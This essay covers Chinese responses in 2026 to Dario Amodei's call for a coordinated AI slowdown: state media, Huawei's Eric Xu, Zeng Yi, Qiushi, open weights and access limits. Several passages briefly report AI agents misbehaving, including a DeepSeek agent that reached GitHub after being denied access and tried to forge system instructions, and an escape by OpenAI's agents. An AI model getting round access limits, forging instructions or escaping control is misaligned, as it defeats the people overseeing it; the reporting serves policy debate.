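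He proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and said Anthropic would do this at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want companies to stop training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), endorsed the proposal.

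Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. He backed limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. He argued that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

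### Suspicion in the state media

Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, replied the next day. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) says it objected to the chip controls, the action on distillation and tighter security for model weights. Chip controls do hold Chinese developers back, but it is harder to see how an American company attacks China by protecting its own model weights from theft.

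China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, followed on 14 September. It called the executives' campaign a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI. The editors compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. They also wrote that the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes that passage at length.

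The foreign ministry's reply sounds harsher in English than in Chinese. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes the spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". For "fear-mongering", the Chinese text that Yicai printed the same afternoon has 威胁叙事, or "threat narratives". Guo was answering a question about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat to the United States, so he was rejecting the idea that China is dangerous. His words don't show that he thought warnings about runaway AI were exaggerated. At the same briefing, he said China would work with other countries on cybersecurity risks, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026).

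That day TC260 also released version 3.0 of its governance framework, in which it warns, as Amodei did, about AI that speeds up its own improvement. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* discussed the framework alongside China Daily's editorial. State newspapers were questioning Amodei's motives for raising a danger that Chinese authorities were also warning about.

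Four days later, Global Times made a more detailed case in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). It pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion in a stock market listing. Anthropic had also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra early that month. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that audits and compliance rules would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them.

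Liu Dian's point about cost is serious, and it would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere. The timing of the listing is weaker evidence. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories had already asked Washington in July to help pace the AI race. If the executives wanted favourable policies, they also met early resistance from President Trump, who described people who called for regulation as "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

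Some Chinese experts told Qi (2026), for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that Americans who wanted a slowdown and Americans who opposed one shared the aim of containing China. The claim has some basis, because American politicians often talk about staying ahead of China. But if these experts count both a slowdown and a refusal to slow down as containment, it is hard to imagine an American policy that would change their minds.

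### Eric Xu's argument from lagging behind

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said on 17 September at the company's annual conference in Shanghai that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He said they might therefore perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot, and that Chinese companies may have to develop faster until they too can "feel the risks". The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* reported that he also wanted a balance between development and managing risk.

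Huawei published its own account of the session on 5 October. In it, as summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Xu added that the progress of Chinese models is relatively transparent because most of them are open.

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of equipment for training advanced models, so it benefits when developers move quickly. The benefit may be small in the short term, since Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet domestic demand. He was also talking about other companies' experience, since Huawei builds models but the leading ones come from its customers and competitors.

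His account of why Chinese developers worry less has some support. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that an Oxford researcher agreed with the premise. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that government decision-makers had similarly treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and began to talk about it more as the models approached the frontier.

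Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He wrote that studying them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from today's models.

By that standard, though, Chinese models are already good enough to learn from. On the day Xu spoke, CAISI put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American models, and Kimi K3 had already completed one simulated attack on a company network.

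Some Chinese developers had also seen the risks. Z.ai delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights a month before Xu's remark, and DeepSeek published its paper on misbehaving agents in the same month as the remark. Colville noted that one of those agents reached GitHub after DeepSeek had denied it access through other channels, and that the model also tried to forge official system instructions.

Xu's argument is stronger on long attacks that need little human help. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GLM-5.3 in Irregular's simulated attacks, and no Chinese developer has reported an escape like that of OpenAI's agents. Self-improving AI may be less of an exception than it seems. According to The Korea Times, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that many in the West underestimate China's progress, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms.

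Even if Xu were right about all of these risks, Chinese developers would not have to speed up to learn about them. They can read about OpenAI's accident and test their own agents for the same behaviour. A lag of a few months gives them time to do this before their models can cause as much damage. The advice is particularly risky for companies that publish weights, because they can't recall a model if they discover a danger only after release.

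Chinese commentators don't always describe their country as behind. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which China Daily carried in August, cited K3 and DeepSeek as reasons for a growing perception that China was "no longer merely catching up". China could be one of the two leading countries and still trail the United States by four months. But anyone who cites China's progress to claim a larger role in governing AI can't also use that gap as a reason to postpone dealing with the risks.

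### Xi Jinping, Qiushi and Zeng Yi

People in China were already talking about AI doom in September, when Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that nobody there did. They soon began talking about it more.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, and said that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates the passage. An AI safety researcher at the conference joked to Paul Triolo, a contributor to the field notes by Graylin and colleagues, that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Xi repeated the point about human control to Trump around their September summit, where the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

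Rebecca Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina forum that neither Xi's speech nor other signals showed whether China's leaders worry about misaligned models as AI safety researchers do. She pointed to an essay that the Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, had published a day earlier. Its idea of human control was broader and included preserving people's own judgement and power. People who let a chatbot make every decision would lose control in that sense, even if the chatbot followed all their instructions.

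Qiushi went much further in November, warning in an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials read Qiushi to learn how the leadership thinks, so the essay makes the subject safer for them to discuss, though it did not require any company to change a release.

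Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, had given more specific advice to officials on 30 September in Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains them. He used "superintelligence" to mean systems more intelligent than people, as distinct from AGI. He cited the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic had had controlling their agents. He warned that an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl is only a matter of time if countries keep putting competition before governance and hiding their problems.

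According to Colville's summary, Zeng recommends that nobody deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it, and that people stay involved whenever AI improves itself. Zeng also wants governments to agree on red lines and to avoid putting AI into every part of human life. That last request is in tension with Beijing's current campaign to bring AI into all industries.

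In his article, Zeng cites the misbehaviour of American agents, worries about AI that improves itself and wants safety work to set the pace of AI development, as Amodei does in his essay. Zeng also belongs to the UN's advisory body on AI and helped to grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, so he knows the international arguments well. Colville thought many of these ideas would be new to Zeng's readers in the Party. The article appeared in a newspaper for training officials, an unlikely place to reassure foreigners, so it is better evidence of real interest than a speech at an international conference would be. Still, Zeng was giving advice and had no power to make policy.

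### Tang Jie's plans for superintelligence

Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals, whereas Zeng wants to hold such systems back. In June, Tang told Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. By August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos, at least in writing exploits.

Tang and Zeng partly agree. Zeng would allow AI to improve itself if people stayed involved, and Tang has promised to invest heavily in safety. But Zeng wants proof of control before anyone deploys superintelligence, while Tang plans to work on capability and safety at the same time. Anthropic has long worked on both at once, and Amodei now says that is no longer enough.

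Z.ai's commitment to open weights makes the order more important. If Z.ai published a model that could improve itself, anyone who downloaded it could let it do so without human involvement, even if Z.ai kept people involved on its own servers. Tang would therefore need Zeng's proof before release, even if he didn't need it before training. He has not publicly committed Z.ai to waiting for it.

### Open weights against monopoly

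Some Chinese developers see open weights as a safeguard in their own right. They worry that a few companies will control the most powerful technology in history and that everyone else will depend on those companies.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, responded most strongly in a blog post on 13 September. Liu imagined one future in which AI greatly raises everyone's living standards, which Liu called communism, and another in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, as in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply, and compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that users of Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post, and that some commenters called Amodei's warnings alarmist.

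The comparison is offensive, but Liu's underlying worry about concentrated power is serious, and many American critics of the large laboratories share it. Liu was also uneasy about AI. In the post, Liu mourns the loss of a skill that took years to perfect and calls the competition between companies a cruel arms race. Liu kept working because other developers would build the same systems anyway. American researchers often give the same reason, which would no longer apply if every developer joined a slowdown.

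In the government's version of the argument, openness is a way for countries to share the benefits of AI. Xi made this case and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the notes by Graylin and colleagues, thinks Beijing's commitment to openness is long-term and goes beyond model weights. Loke also thinks China's leaders reject the idea that a lead of a few months decides everything.

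Chinese officials call what they offer an international public good. Economists define a public good as something that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using, such as a lighthouse. Published weights fit this definition well. A clinic in Laos can run GLM-5.3 without taking it away from a bank in Brazil. Because nobody can be kept from using the weights, no one can monopolize them, but no one can control their misuse by criminals either.

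Openness also has strategic uses. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium wrote for DigiChina that free models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. A country that builds its public services on Qwen can keep its copy if relations with Beijing worsen, which it could not do with a model on Anthropic's servers. But the country would still depend on Alibaba for the next version.

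### The proposal to limit foreign access

In June, China Daily published an attack on American restrictions, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Wang and Zhang described how Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline everywhere. Wang and Zhang compared the order to the Cold War.

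Less than two weeks later, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Future models might stay inside the country or never become public, according to ChinaTalk. The discussions included unreleased models.

Two security arguments support such limits, and they call for different rules. The first is that a powerful model could help enemies and criminals break into Chinese systems. ChinaTalk noted that state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity. It also argued that the benefits of an open release are spread thinly, through better publicity and pressure on American companies, while the harm would fall on a security state that does not want to share hacking tools. The second is that foreigners would acquire valuable Chinese technology. A Financial Times headline that the Hoover Institution (2026) reproduced suggests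 that this concern was important, because it mentions keeping "star start-ups" as well as advanced technologies from the West.

A ban on foreign access would protect trade secrets, but it would leave Chinese criminals free to use the model. The ban would also be impossible to enforce if companies still published the weights in China, since one person could copy the files abroad. A company could keep a model inside China only by running it on its own servers and checking who its users are. That would end open release for the best models, whatever the regulators' reason for the ban.

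In July, four ChinaTalk writers estimated what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Three rated staged access, starting with ministries and trusted companies, as the most likely outcome or tied for most likely. The fourth expected the state to keep the model secret. The restrictions so far have been milder. Z.ai itself staged the release of GLM-5.3 and published the weights within two weeks, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November. Beijing has proposed a ban on exporting AI that generates malicious software, which is much narrower than closing every frontier model.

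If the wider limits became law, China would be doing what Wang and Zhang condemned in June, and Beijing would find it harder to argue that American restrictions are meant only to preserve a monopoly. The limits could still be justified, since both governments may have good reason to restrict who can use a model that is good at hacking.

### Who sets the rules

In the week of the dispute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI's risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Zeng's article supports his claim of broad agreement, and the notes by Alvin Graylin and colleagues support his claim about the differences. Graylin concluded from the July conference that proposals to guard against loss of control would probably gain little support in China, while joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons had better prospects.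 The Qiushi essay may mean that these priorities have begun to change.

Tse was talking about experts, but the September dispute was mostly between executives, newspapers and a foreign ministry. They argued much less about the size of the danger than about who would write the rules. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the slowdown was at its core a fight over the power to define the industry's rules.

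China's history also suggests that Beijing doesn't object to slowing down as such. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported. Beijing now plans a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse said would be the world's first. It relies on official standards, security assessments and outside tests, so the state decides when to delay a product. It has not proposed permanent outside monitors inside companies, the step Amodei offered first.

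Questioning who writes the rules doesn't answer Amodei's warning. Agents that can hijack the internet would be just as dangerous if Anthropic had raised the alarm to please investors. To answer the warning, Chinese critics would need to show that such agents are unlikely or that a slowdown wouldn't help, and most of them didn't try to show either.

One of their complaints does concern risk. Global Times wrote that excluding China would increase the danger of losing control of AI. A Fudan University commentary on an earlier proposal for a pause likewise said that a pause could work only if strong laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and others could verify that they had. Amodei accepts that global coordination is necessary, but he would combine it with chip controls that China sees as hostile. Those controls may give American companies enough of a lead to slow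 down safely, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to refuse to slow down.

Distrust can also make people dismiss good evidence. Zhang thinks Chinese observers underestimate how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs about AI and democracy. One of Zhang's Chinese acquaintances, who has had a long career close to the AI industry, could hardly believe that Amodei's support for export controls came simply from his commitment to democracy. A reader who suspects a commercial motive behind that support may also suspect one behind a report of misbehaving agents.

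Rules that did not come from the United States might be better received. At the July conference in Shanghai, several people told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work and possibly linked to the UN. They were willing in principle to accept outside checks, but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.
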